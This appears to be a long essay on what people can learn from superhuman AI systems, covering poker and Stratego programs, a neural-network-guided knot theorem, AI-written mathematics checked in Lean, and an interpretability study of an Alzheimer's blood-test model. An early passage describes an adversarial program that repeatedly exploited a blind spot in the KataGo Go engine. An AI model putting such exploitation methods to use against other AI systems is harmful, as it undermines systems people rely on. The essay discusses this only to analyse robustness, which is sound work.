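Wu says that a notable ring turns up in top professional play only once every few years, and that it usually makes the news in the Go world when it does. A player who reviews their own games with KataGo may never meet one, so the weakness is little reason to stop using KataGo as a study partner. It matters more against an opponent who tries to produce the rare position, as the adversary did in game after game.

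People have blind spots too, but no champion has had to face an opponent trained on millions of games against an exact copy of them. Such training might well find weaknesses in any human player. A commenter on the blog post says that if someone used unlimited access to a simulation of Magnus Carlsen to train a program that found a winning line, it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten him.

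The comparison is fair, but the kind of weakness also matters. Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over at the critical moment and reliably do much better. A flaw in a champion's opening preparation would rarely meet that test, because an ordinary player would not know the right reply either. KataGo's mistake meets it, because an amateur can save the ring almost every time. A champion who lost to the trap would also probably avoid it in the next game, but a fixed copy of KataGo can fall into it 1,048 times in a row.

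## Poker and Stratego: strategy with hidden information

In poker and Stratego, unlike in chess and Go, each player has information the other can't see, and a move can reveal some of it. A player who always acts the same way in the same situation becomes easy to read, so a good strategy has to be partly random. People could often learn from a superhuman program in these games how frequently to make a move, rather than which move to make.

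Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two of the best-known poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus. Their paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to show why the search methods of chess programs fail in games with hidden information. If the opponent picks each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all have an expected result of zero. A program that looked one move ahead would rate them equally and might play rock every time. But the value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it, because the opponent can respond to frequent rock by switching to paper.

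In the Nash equilibrium of this game, both players pick each option a third of the time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses and the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

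### How often to bluff

The same idea gives an exact answer to a simple poker problem. In the last round of a hand, the pot holds P dollars and one of two players bets B dollars. The opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by paying B dollars to compare hands. Suppose the bettor's hand either beats the opponent's or is worthless, and the opponent can't tell which. Betting with the worthless hand is a bluff.

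If a fraction q of the bets are bluffs, a caller wins P + B with probability q and loses B otherwise. Calling and folding are equally good when

q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, so q = B/(P + 2B).

For a pot-sized bet, q is one third. With $100 in the pot and a bet of $100, the caller on average wins $200 once and loses $100 twice in every three calls, and so breaks even. For a $200 bet into the same pot, q is two fifths, because the caller then wins $300 twice and loses $200 three times in every five calls. If the bettor bluffs more often than this, the opponent profits by always calling. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time, and the bettor's strong hands win only the pot.

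The opponent also has a target calling frequency. A bluff risks a bet of B to win a pot of P, so it breaks even when the opponent calls P/(P + B) of the time. That is half the time against a pot-sized bet and a third of the time against a bet of twice the pot.

At these frequencies, a worthless hand does equally well whether the player bluffs or gives up, so no single bluff is right or wrong. This makes a player's learning hard to measure. Schut and colleagues could mark a grandmaster's answer by comparing it with AlphaZero's move, but a poker player's bluffing frequency can be estimated only from many bets. The difference between bluffing frequencies of one third and two fifths would be twice the typical sampling error after about 200 bets.

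The formula also gives a reason for very large bets, which can look reckless. Suppose a player reaches this situation 100 times, 30 of them with a strong hand. A pot-sized bet allows 15 bluffs alongside the 30 strong hands, while a bet of twice the pot allows 20. Since the opponent gains nothing by calling instead of folding, each bet wins the value of the pot on average, so the larger size earns five more pots over the 100 hands. Real hands are more complicated because the opponent may also be strong.

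### What the poker programs did differently

Libratus and Pluribus played no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, shares up to five public ones and may bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017 Libratus played the two-player version against four professionals who specialised in it. Brown and Sandholm (2018) report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands across 120,000 hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Pluribus played the six-player version in 2019, at a table with five professionals. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands across 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, so it was probably better than the professionals, but this is less certain than for Libratus.

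Libratus changed its bet sizes in the later rounds from one hand to the next, which forced its opponents to keep adapting. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* explains that Pluribus often made "donk bets", which professionals usually consider a mistake. In a donk bet, a player ends one betting round by calling and then opens the next with a bet, instead of waiting for the opponent who had been betting. Brown has said that Pluribus also sometimes bet far more than people tend to, and that professionals thought this could be right in some cases.

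Pluribus's strategy matched human strategy on other points. Early in training it sometimes limped, or entered a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising, but it gradually stopped. Professionals already considered limping a mistake for everyone except the player who has posted half a big blind.

The donk bets are weaker evidence of a human mistake than they seem. When a balanced strategy uses two actions in the same situation, both have about the same expected result, so a professional who never made a donk bet may have lost very little. Pluribus also considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time, and with other sizes it might have made donk bets more or less often. Its training method also isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when there are more than two players. Pluribus's results show that its strategy was strong as a whole, but they don't show whether each part of it was sound.

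In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of Pluribus, Brown said that some of its strategies might change how professionals play, though most professionals could not yet have studied the program. Researchers could test this forecast by counting donk bets and very large bets in records of professional games before and after 2019. But even a clear increase might not be due to Pluribus, because players can also study with solvers, programs that calculate approximate equilibria for situations the player enters. The team withheld Pluribus's code, so players could not use it to analyze their own hands as Go professionals could analyze their games with Leela Zero.

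### Calculated strategies and learned ones

Libratus and Pluribus found their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation. Each program plays simulated hands against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for every action at every decision point. Suppose it can fold, call or raise, and starts by choosing each a third of the time. It works out that folding would have earned 0, calling 4 and raising 5, an average of 3. It adds −3 to the regret for folding, +1 for calling and +2 for raising. Next time, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so it calls a third of the time and raises two thirds of the time. In two-player games, the average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

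Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to store, so Libratus treated similar bets and similar hands as identical. For the third betting round, it sorted 55 million combinations of cards into 2.5 million groups. When play reached that round, Libratus recalculated the rest of the hand in finer detail. Pluribus also combined a stored strategy with calculation during play. Computing the stored strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, and Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at about $144.

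The stored strategy is in effect a huge table of how often to take each action in each situation. Neither program relied on a deep neural network, so there are no layers of activations that could hide a concept. Their use of donk bets and very large bets therefore came from calculation. It may show that people had misjudged the game, but it is not evidence that neural networks learn concepts people lack.

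The table isn't easy to learn from, even though a player can look up every number in it. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) describes such strategies as massive binary files that people can't understand. A player can find out how often to bluff in one situation without learning what that situation has in common with others.

Other poker programs do use deep networks. DeepStack, developed at about the same time as Libratus, calculated only part of the way through a hand in the first two betting rounds and used a network to estimate the value of the positions it reached. A position's value depends on what both players might be holding, so the estimate had to take into account the probability of each of the 1,326 possible hands. DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game. ReBeL, which Brown and others introduced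 in 2020, combines search with deep networks that learn through self-play.

These networks could contain an unfamiliar concept, such as a new way to judge which player's possible hands are stronger overall. As with AlphaZero, though, the programs' success could also come from calculation during play.

### Stratego and DeepNash

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board, and the opponent sees their positions but not their identities. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces and the weaker one leaves the board. The highest piece is the 10, but a Spy can capture it by attacking first. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so the methods that worked for poker are far too slow.

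DeepMind's DeepNash chose its moves with a neural network and did not look ahead. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when a player who favours rock learns to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again. To prevent this, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues penalised DeepNash during training for departing from a reference strategy (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Once its play had settled, they made its current strategy the new reference and repeated the process. In simple games, this method provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

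DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and reached third place in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe several bluffs from these games. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, which is a 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent sent a Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent took for a weaker piece's bluff. The opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

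DeepNash also gave up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it assigned that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it was behind by a 7 and an 8, but it had revealed none of its remaining pieces, while the opponent had revealed a 10, a 9, an 8 and two 7s. The network's value output still put DeepNash's chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won.

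DeepNash did not search, so its good moves must come mainly from what the network learned. This is harder to establish for AlphaZero, which does search. But good moves don't show that the network represents what the opponent believes. Perolat and colleagues point out that words such as "deception" describe how a human observer might interpret the play. The bluffing formula has no term for an intention to deceive, and self-play will reinforce a bluff if it wins often enough.

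DeepNash was also weaker than its record suggests. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that most players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

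### A superhuman Stratego program

Sokota and colleagues built the first superhuman Stratego program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000 in computing costs. One network arranges its pieces, another proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a third, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the belief network generates many plausible arrangements of those pieces. Ataraxos plays each candidate move forward from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, averages the estimated results, and adjusts the move network's probabilities accordingly. It then picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

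In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. That makes the result more convincing, but 20 games is a small test compared with the millions that the Go adversary played against KataGo. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, another game with hidden information, by 189 to 67 and 32 to 18.

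In tests of different versions of Ataraxos, the move network alone had an Elo rating of 2095, and the full program, which adds search, had 2218. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network's predictions with those for an opponent who plays at random, the full program's rating fell to 2148. Learned beliefs about hidden pieces probably improve its decisions, then, although the margins of error for the two search versions overlap slightly. When they instead let the search depart freely from the move network's probabilities, the rating fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

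Players noticed several unusual habits in Ataraxos's play. It often puts its Flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend, and keeps its Scouts until late in the game. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, and makes others that people consider far too risky. These habits are promising candidates for new strategic ideas, but they were found by observing its play, not its activations. As with the donk bet, the program's overall success doesn't show which habits contribute to it.

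### Has anyone found a concept inside these networks?

No one seems to have published an attempt to extract a new concept from DeepStack, ReBeL, DeepNash or Ataraxos. In the closest work, *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of network, a small language-model-style transformer, on records of poker hands. They used probes to look for two concepts that every serious player knows: the rank of a hand and its equity, which is its expected share of the pot. They could decode both from the activations, but they mostly used nonlinear probes, which can do some of the calculation themselves.

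Schut and colleagues' chess method would be difficult to apply directly to these games, because it drops pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. In a game that requires randomness, those near-ties include many of the most interesting decisions, such as whether to bluff. Researchers would do better to compare situations in which the network bluffs often with similar ones in which it bluffs rarely.

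Ataraxos would be a good place to start because its code is public, whereas DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works. Researchers could use the belief network from the opponent's side to estimate how strongly the opponent should suspect that a piece is the 10. They could then train a probe to read that estimate from the move network's activations, amplify the direction it finds, and see whether the program bluffs with that piece more often. More bluffing would be evidence that the move network uses something like a concept of the opponent's suspicion. People already have that concept, but a similar experiment might reveal an unfamiliar way of using it.

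### What can a player learn from a solver?

The most direct thing to learn from a solver is how often to take each action, but people are bad at following these frequencies. Darren Elias, a professional who played against Pluribus, told AFP in *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019) that its major strength was mixing its actions at random. He said people try to do the same, but most can't do it consistently. A player who should bluff a third of the time could use a watch, and bluff only when the second hand is in the first third of the dial. Knowing the right frequency is harder, because nobody can memorise the frequencies for more than a tiny fraction of the possible situations.

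Rules let players cover more situations while remembering less. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016) describes a way to learn such rules from solved games, and Ganzfried and Chiswick used machine learning to find a simple rule that performs significantly better than the best earlier one. Dimitris Bertsimas and Alex Paskov trained a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, to imitate a calculated strategy. According to *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2023), the tree played almost as well as a neural network trained on the same strategy. These examples of distillation show that a simple model can capture much of a complex strategy, but they don't show that people play better after learning the simple model. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), which proposes another format for such rules, leaves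 experiments on people to future work.

A player might also develop an intuition for situations that no memorised number or rule covers. Researchers could test this by asking solver-trained players how often to bluff with a bet of five times the pot, a size few will have studied. Someone who had memorised only the figures for common bets might say 40 per cent, while someone who knew the formula would say 45. The researchers could then change the situation so that the opponent sometimes holds the best possible hand, which breaks the formula's assumptions. Players who still came close to the solver's new answer, but could not give a rule for it, would have learned something more like intuition.

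## Knot theory: from a network's prediction to a theorem

People can test an idea from a game-playing program only by trying it on more positions, and it may fail on one they never try. In pure mathematics, they can sometimes prove that a pattern has no exceptions. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to look for patterns that mathematicians had missed, and one of them led to a theorem about knots.

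### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots count as the same if someone could move and stretch one into the other without cutting it or passing it through itself. This can be hard to judge from a drawing, so mathematicians calculate invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under this moving and stretching. Two knots with different values of an invariant are different knots.

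The signature, written σ, is an algebraic invariant. To calculate it, a mathematician chooses a surface whose edge is the knot, draws loops on the surface, and records in a square table how the loops wind around one another. The signature is the number of the table's positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For a knot, it is always even.

Geometric invariants come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one curved geometry of the kind called hyperbolic, so any measurement of that geometry, such as its volume, is an invariant of the knot. Other measurements describe a tube around the knot. The tube's surface is flat in this geometry, so it unrolls into a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, runs once around it. If the longitude lies along the horizontal axis, λ is a single positive number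 and μ has a horizontal part *a* and a vertical part *b*.

Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who worked on the project, describes knot theory as split into quite distinct subfields, each with plenty of its own invariants (*Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures*, 2023). The signature and the hyperbolic measurements belong to different subfields, and nobody had known they were related.

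### From a prediction to a formula

Davies and colleagues suspected that some such relation existed. They calculated invariants for about 1.7 million knots from a published census and a million random ones. Then they trained a network with three layers of 300 neurons to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. On random knots not used in training, it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It was never wrong by more than 2, the gap between consecutive possible signatures.

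To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated for each input xᵢ

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's prediction error. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that measurement would change the error a lot. The idea is similar to the sensitivity score for concept vectors, but it applies to the network's inputs and not to its activations. The longitude and the two parts of the meridian stood out. A new network that received only these three numbers predicted the signature just as well, which is better evidence than the scores alone that they contain the relevant information.

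The mathematicians then plotted the signature against *a*, with colours for λ, and saw that the signature and *a* usually had the same sign. They eventually found a single quantity that captured the relation, which they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λa/(a² + b²).

Re means the real part of a complex number, which here is the horizontal part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If you start on the meridian and walk straight along the tube, at right angles to the meridian, until you meet it again, you will have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope.

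In general, a knot's slope is close to twice its signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for several knots. One with 12 crossings has λ = 27.7228, a = −1.2838 and b = 0.5145, so its slope is about −18.6, while twice its signature of −8 is −16. The much simpler stevedore knot has a slope of about 1.8 and a signature of 0. A straight-line model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, the same as the original network.

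### Counterexamples, a repair and a proof

The first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians then tried to break it with about 36,000 knots made from specially chosen braids, and succeeded.

A simpler family of knots shows why it fails. The family is made by giving q full twists to three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction. When q is large, the slope is about −9q and the signature about −4q, so the slope and twice the signature differ by about q. This gap grows without limit as q increases, but the volume stays below a fixed bound, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can work.

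Such heavily twisted knots are presumably rare in a random sample, and Lackenby says one difficulty with the method is that machine learning tends to ignore outliers. KataGo had the same problem with rings of stones. A network that is right about nearly all knots can still suggest a false rule. The mathematicians found the exceptions in this case because they needed a statement they could prove.

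The repaired version is a theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

The new term, inj(K), measures how cramped the space around the knot is. A ball inflated around any point in that space eventually runs into itself because the space loops back. The ball's radius when this happens is the injectivity radius at that point, and inj(K) is the smallest such radius outside the tube. Heavy twisting creates a very short loop, which makes inj(K) small, and each halving of inj(K) makes the gap the theorem allows eight times as large.

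The same c has to work for all hyperbolic knots. It must be at least 0.234 to fit the data, and Davies and colleagues think that 0.3 may be enough. If so, a knot with volume 10 and injectivity radius 1 would have a gap of at most 3, while one with the same volume and half the radius could have a gap of up to 24. In practice the injectivity radius is rarely very small, so the slope is usually a good guide to the signature.

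The proof uses no machine learning. The mathematicians divide the space around the knot into tetrahedra and show that they need at most a constant times vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³ of them. They use these pieces to build a surface whose edge runs once along the tube and n times around it, where n is the even number closest to the slope. A 1978 theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the signature as n/2 plus a correction that depends on the surface. The surface has a limited number of pieces, which limits the size of the correction.

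Topologists often build new spaces by removing the tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. Each way of gluing has a number, and a few exceptional numbers produce a space that isn't hyperbolic. The theorem implies that these lie near −2σ, which narrows the search for them. For one well-known knot with signature −8, −2σ is 16, and the exceptional numbers all lie between 16 and 20. Davies and colleagues believe that nobody had noticed this connection before.

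### What the network contributed

The network provided evidence that a relation existed, and its sensitivities pointed to three of a dozen or more measurements. People had chosen to look for a link between these two parts of knot theory and had picked the signature as the target. DeepMind (2021) credits Lackenby with discovering the slope, guided by the network's sensitivities. The mathematicians also produced the counterexamples and the proof.

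Lackenby gives the network a little more credit, writing in his slides, "The machine knew all along!" The next two inputs on its list of important ones, the injectivity radius and the lengths of short loops, appear in the theorem and in a refined version of it. His remark is generous, since a network without those inputs was just as accurate, and the mathematicians first proposed a conjecture that left them out. But they could have used the list to decide where to look for a correction.

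Nobody seems to have checked whether the network represents the slope internally. Researchers could train a probe to read the slope from the network's activations, then change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the predicted signature changes as the formula implies. The knot result is good evidence that people can learn something new by studying a network's predictions, but it is weaker evidence about learned representations, because the original researchers examined only how the output depended on the inputs.

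The paper's second result, about symmetric groups, depended more on the network. A symmetric group consists of all the ways to rearrange a list of a given length. Any suitable pair of rearrangements has a graph, which shows how swaps lead from one to the other, and a polynomial that matters in the study of symmetry. A conjecture from the early 1980s holds that the graph determines the polynomial even without labels on its parts. Williamson (2023) recounts in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* that a network trained on about 20,000 graphs predicted the polynomials with about 98 per cent accuracy. The parts of the graph that most affected its predictions contained unusually many swaps involving the first or last item, although the network had not received those labels. This led the mathematicians to split each graph into a many-dimensional cube and a smaller graph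 of the same kind, and they proved that one such split always gives the polynomial. They also conjectured that every split of this type works, which would settle the original question, and checked this for about three million graphs. By 2023 the new conjecture was still unproven but had prompted at least four further papers.

### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

Ernest Davis (2021), a computer scientist at New York University, argued that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have sufficed. He accepted that it played a much larger part in the result on symmetric groups, but thought this use was similar in kind to decades of experimental mathematics. He also objected to the claim that the networks guided human intuition, saying they mainly showed that many possible conjectures were false and a few might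 be worth studying.

The proof paper partly supports him. In a section on the data, Davies and colleagues write that their first scatter plots compared various pairs of invariants, and that the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and *a*. Elsewhere they credit machine learning with this observation. If a scatter plot was enough to reveal the correlation, the network may have done little more than confirm that it was worth pursuing. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) describes a more systematic search, whose most interesting results also mostly connected single invariants with each other, so simple plots seem a reasonable place to start.

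Davies and colleagues don't seem to have answered Davis directly. The University of Oxford, where two of the mathematicians work, said in its announcement that the progress would have been difficult without machine learning because there are so many invariants to compare. Adam Wagner, a mathematician quoted in The Next Web (2021), stressed that it saves time, since a mathematician might otherwise spend weeks or months trying to prove something false. That is compatible with Davis's description of what the networks did but makes the contribution sound more valuable.

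Later work showed that a much smaller network is enough. *KAN* (2024) introduces a type of network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, so that people can inspect the curves to see what the network is doing. A version with about 200 adjustable numbers reached 81.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for DeepMind's network, which had about 300,000. The paper also reports that another group reached 80 per cent using an ordinary network with 60 adjustable numbers. *CVKAN* (2025) reports 83.5 per cent for a similar small network, in which the longitude and meridian again mattered most.

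The small networks can also suggest formulas. One had an accuracy of 84.0 per cent, slightly better than the 83.1 per cent for the slope on the same data, but was too tangled to explain anything. When the researchers told the program to look for a ratio, it produced

4.76λa/(3.09b + 6.05a² + 3.54b²),

which resembles the slope and was 82.8 per cent accurate. This is a form of distillation, and researchers have tried the same approach in medicine. Here the program needed a hint that people could give because they already knew the answer.

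These results suggest Davis was right about the size of the model, but they don't show that someone using ordinary statistics in 2021 would have found the slope, since its relation to the original measurements isn't linear. A fair test would give mathematicians the same kind of data for another pair of subfields, let some use only plots and standard regression, and compare what they found.

### Answers that people can check but not explain

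Other systems have produced mathematical results that people can verify easily but learn little from. For example, multiplying two 2-by-2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications by the usual method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 tables in 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treats the search for such methods as a game and learns it much as AlphaZero learned chess, found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic test to select the best ones, found a method that needs 48 and works for ordinary numbers.

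Anyone can check these methods by writing out the products and adding them up, but a list of 47 products doesn't explain why 47 are enough or show whether 46 would be. The knot theorem came with a quantity that people can picture and a reason why twisting makes the simpler rule fail, so people can apply the idea to other questions.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 presents this problem on a far larger scale. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Most took about three hours of computing each. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) lists a claimed result on the same subject as AlphaTensor's work, a method for multiplying large n-by-n tables in roughly n^2.25 steps, compared with n³ for the usual method, though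 it has no practical use yet.

### Why a formal proof can replace inspection

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the checker can therefore rely on the proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it, even if that system has blind spots as bad as KataGo's. A proof about all knots also covers the rare ones that no dataset contains. Advice on a chess opening or a medical treatment comes with no comparable guarantee.

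Before such tools existed, people checked proofs by hand, which can fail when a proof is very long. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

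Even with Lean, people have to read the statement and its definitions. If someone had defined "knot" so that only a plain circle qualified, a theorem about all knots could pass the check without applying to real knots. People also have to confirm that the Lean proof matches the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports on a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The study, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result may well be sound, but Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

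Some of the October manuscripts don't have Lean proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had one, according to thezvi. Readers of such papers may instead ask other AI systems to look for errors. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, a mathematician's account of working with language models, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models. Their objections often save time, but he still reads the argument critically himself, because their agreement doesn't prove it right.

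A formal proof can also fail to show readers why a theorem is true. Anyone who follows the line 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) sees why the sum of two even numbers is even. But a long Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to check, and the check doesn't distinguish the one clever idea from thousands of routine steps. People can therefore be certain of the result without being able to use the idea behind it elsewhere.

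### What mathematicians have learned so far

The Navier–Stokes proof has taught people very little, according to the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. The October papers have a similar problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

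These judgments came within days or weeks of publication, so they may reflect how the papers are written more than whether they contain ideas worth learning. In an earlier and more encouraging case, OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026 to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, a week later, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. They had evidently understood the proof well enough to use its idea on a new problem.

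The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the same to be possible for the October results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 groups could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He notes that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Many mathematicians would see that as a loss. *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, in the Hindustan Times, describes an open letter in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of the subject. Terence Tao, another medallist, argued in a lecture that month that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

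OpenAI has said it will fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results, but it released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups. Research on software might help people understand the rest. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that lessons about how people understand programs will carry over to proofs, and draws on his studies of programmers who thought aloud while maintaining code. Researchers could record mathematicians thinking aloud as they read an AI-written proof, then give them a related problem that the proof doesn't solve. If these mathematicians did better than equally skilled colleagues who had seen only the theorem, they would have learned something from the proof.

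## Medicine: signals in blood and scans that doctors had not noticed

Neural networks have picked up signals in blood samples, retinal photographs and X-rays that doctors had not noticed. It has been harder to find out what the signals are, and whether they come from patients' bodies or from how the data was collected. A pattern that holds in one hospital's records, for example, may come from the way that hospital stores blood or takes X-rays. Doctors can't prove a pattern the way mathematicians prove a theorem, so they can only test it on patients.

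### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Many fragments have similar lengths, because cells wind their DNA around protein spools, forming nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools. The DNA around one spool is 147 base pairs (letters of the genetic code) long, or 167 with the piece that links it to the next. Fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that affect how cells use their genes.

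The biotechnology company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on such sequences. Pleiades has 7 billion adjustable numbers and learned partly by predicting the next item in a fragment, either a letter of DNA or a methyl group. The company then added a classifier to detect Alzheimer's. For each chosen region of the genome, the classifier combines Pleiades' activations for a person's fragments into one summary, then combines the summaries into a diagnosis. Its training data came from an Oxford University study of 81 people. About half had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the others were similar in age and sex.

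Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes what the classifier relies on. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked on the analysis with Prima Mente. The team first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a DNA fragment's length and methylation, but were less accurate at predicting which part of the genome it came from.

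The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The team was surprised because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length.

The gradients are fairly good evidence that the classifier uses something related to length. But Goodfire describes no experiment that removes the nine features or changes the fragments. A longer fragment also has room for more methyl groups, so a feature that tracks length may partly respond to the number of methyl groups. Researchers could trim fragments without changing the methylation of what remains, feed them to Pleiades, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

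Goodfire also looked at how Pleiades arranges fragments of different lengths. In a three-dimensional plot of the activations, the fragments lie along a U-shaped curve in order of length. The team measured how sharply the curve bends at each point to look for lengths that Pleiades encodes especially precisely. According to the results section, the curve bends least at around 167 base pairs, but according to the discussion, the bending peaks at 147 and 167. This contradiction makes it hard to tell whether Pleiades encodes these biologically important lengths differently.

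### From nine features to eleven measures

A laboratory can't measure a feature of Pleiades directly, so the team converted the finding into quantities a laboratory can measure. They calculated seven statistics for each of 354 regions of the genome, such as the average fragment length and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome. This gave 2,478 candidate measures.

Laboratories may handle blood differently, so the team replaced each person's values with ranks. If the average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 165 and 170, and a laboratory's procedure shortens every fragment by 5, the averages become 155, 160 and 165 but their ranks stay the same. Ranking would not remove an effect that is stronger in some regions than in others.

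The team then resampled the training group 100 times and kept the eleven measures that helped to separate patients from controls in at least 90 of the samples. A simple weighted formula based on these measures had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, who differed from the training group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The team repeated the procedure with two kinds of measure that other researchers had already linked to Alzheimer's: methylation and estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

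| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

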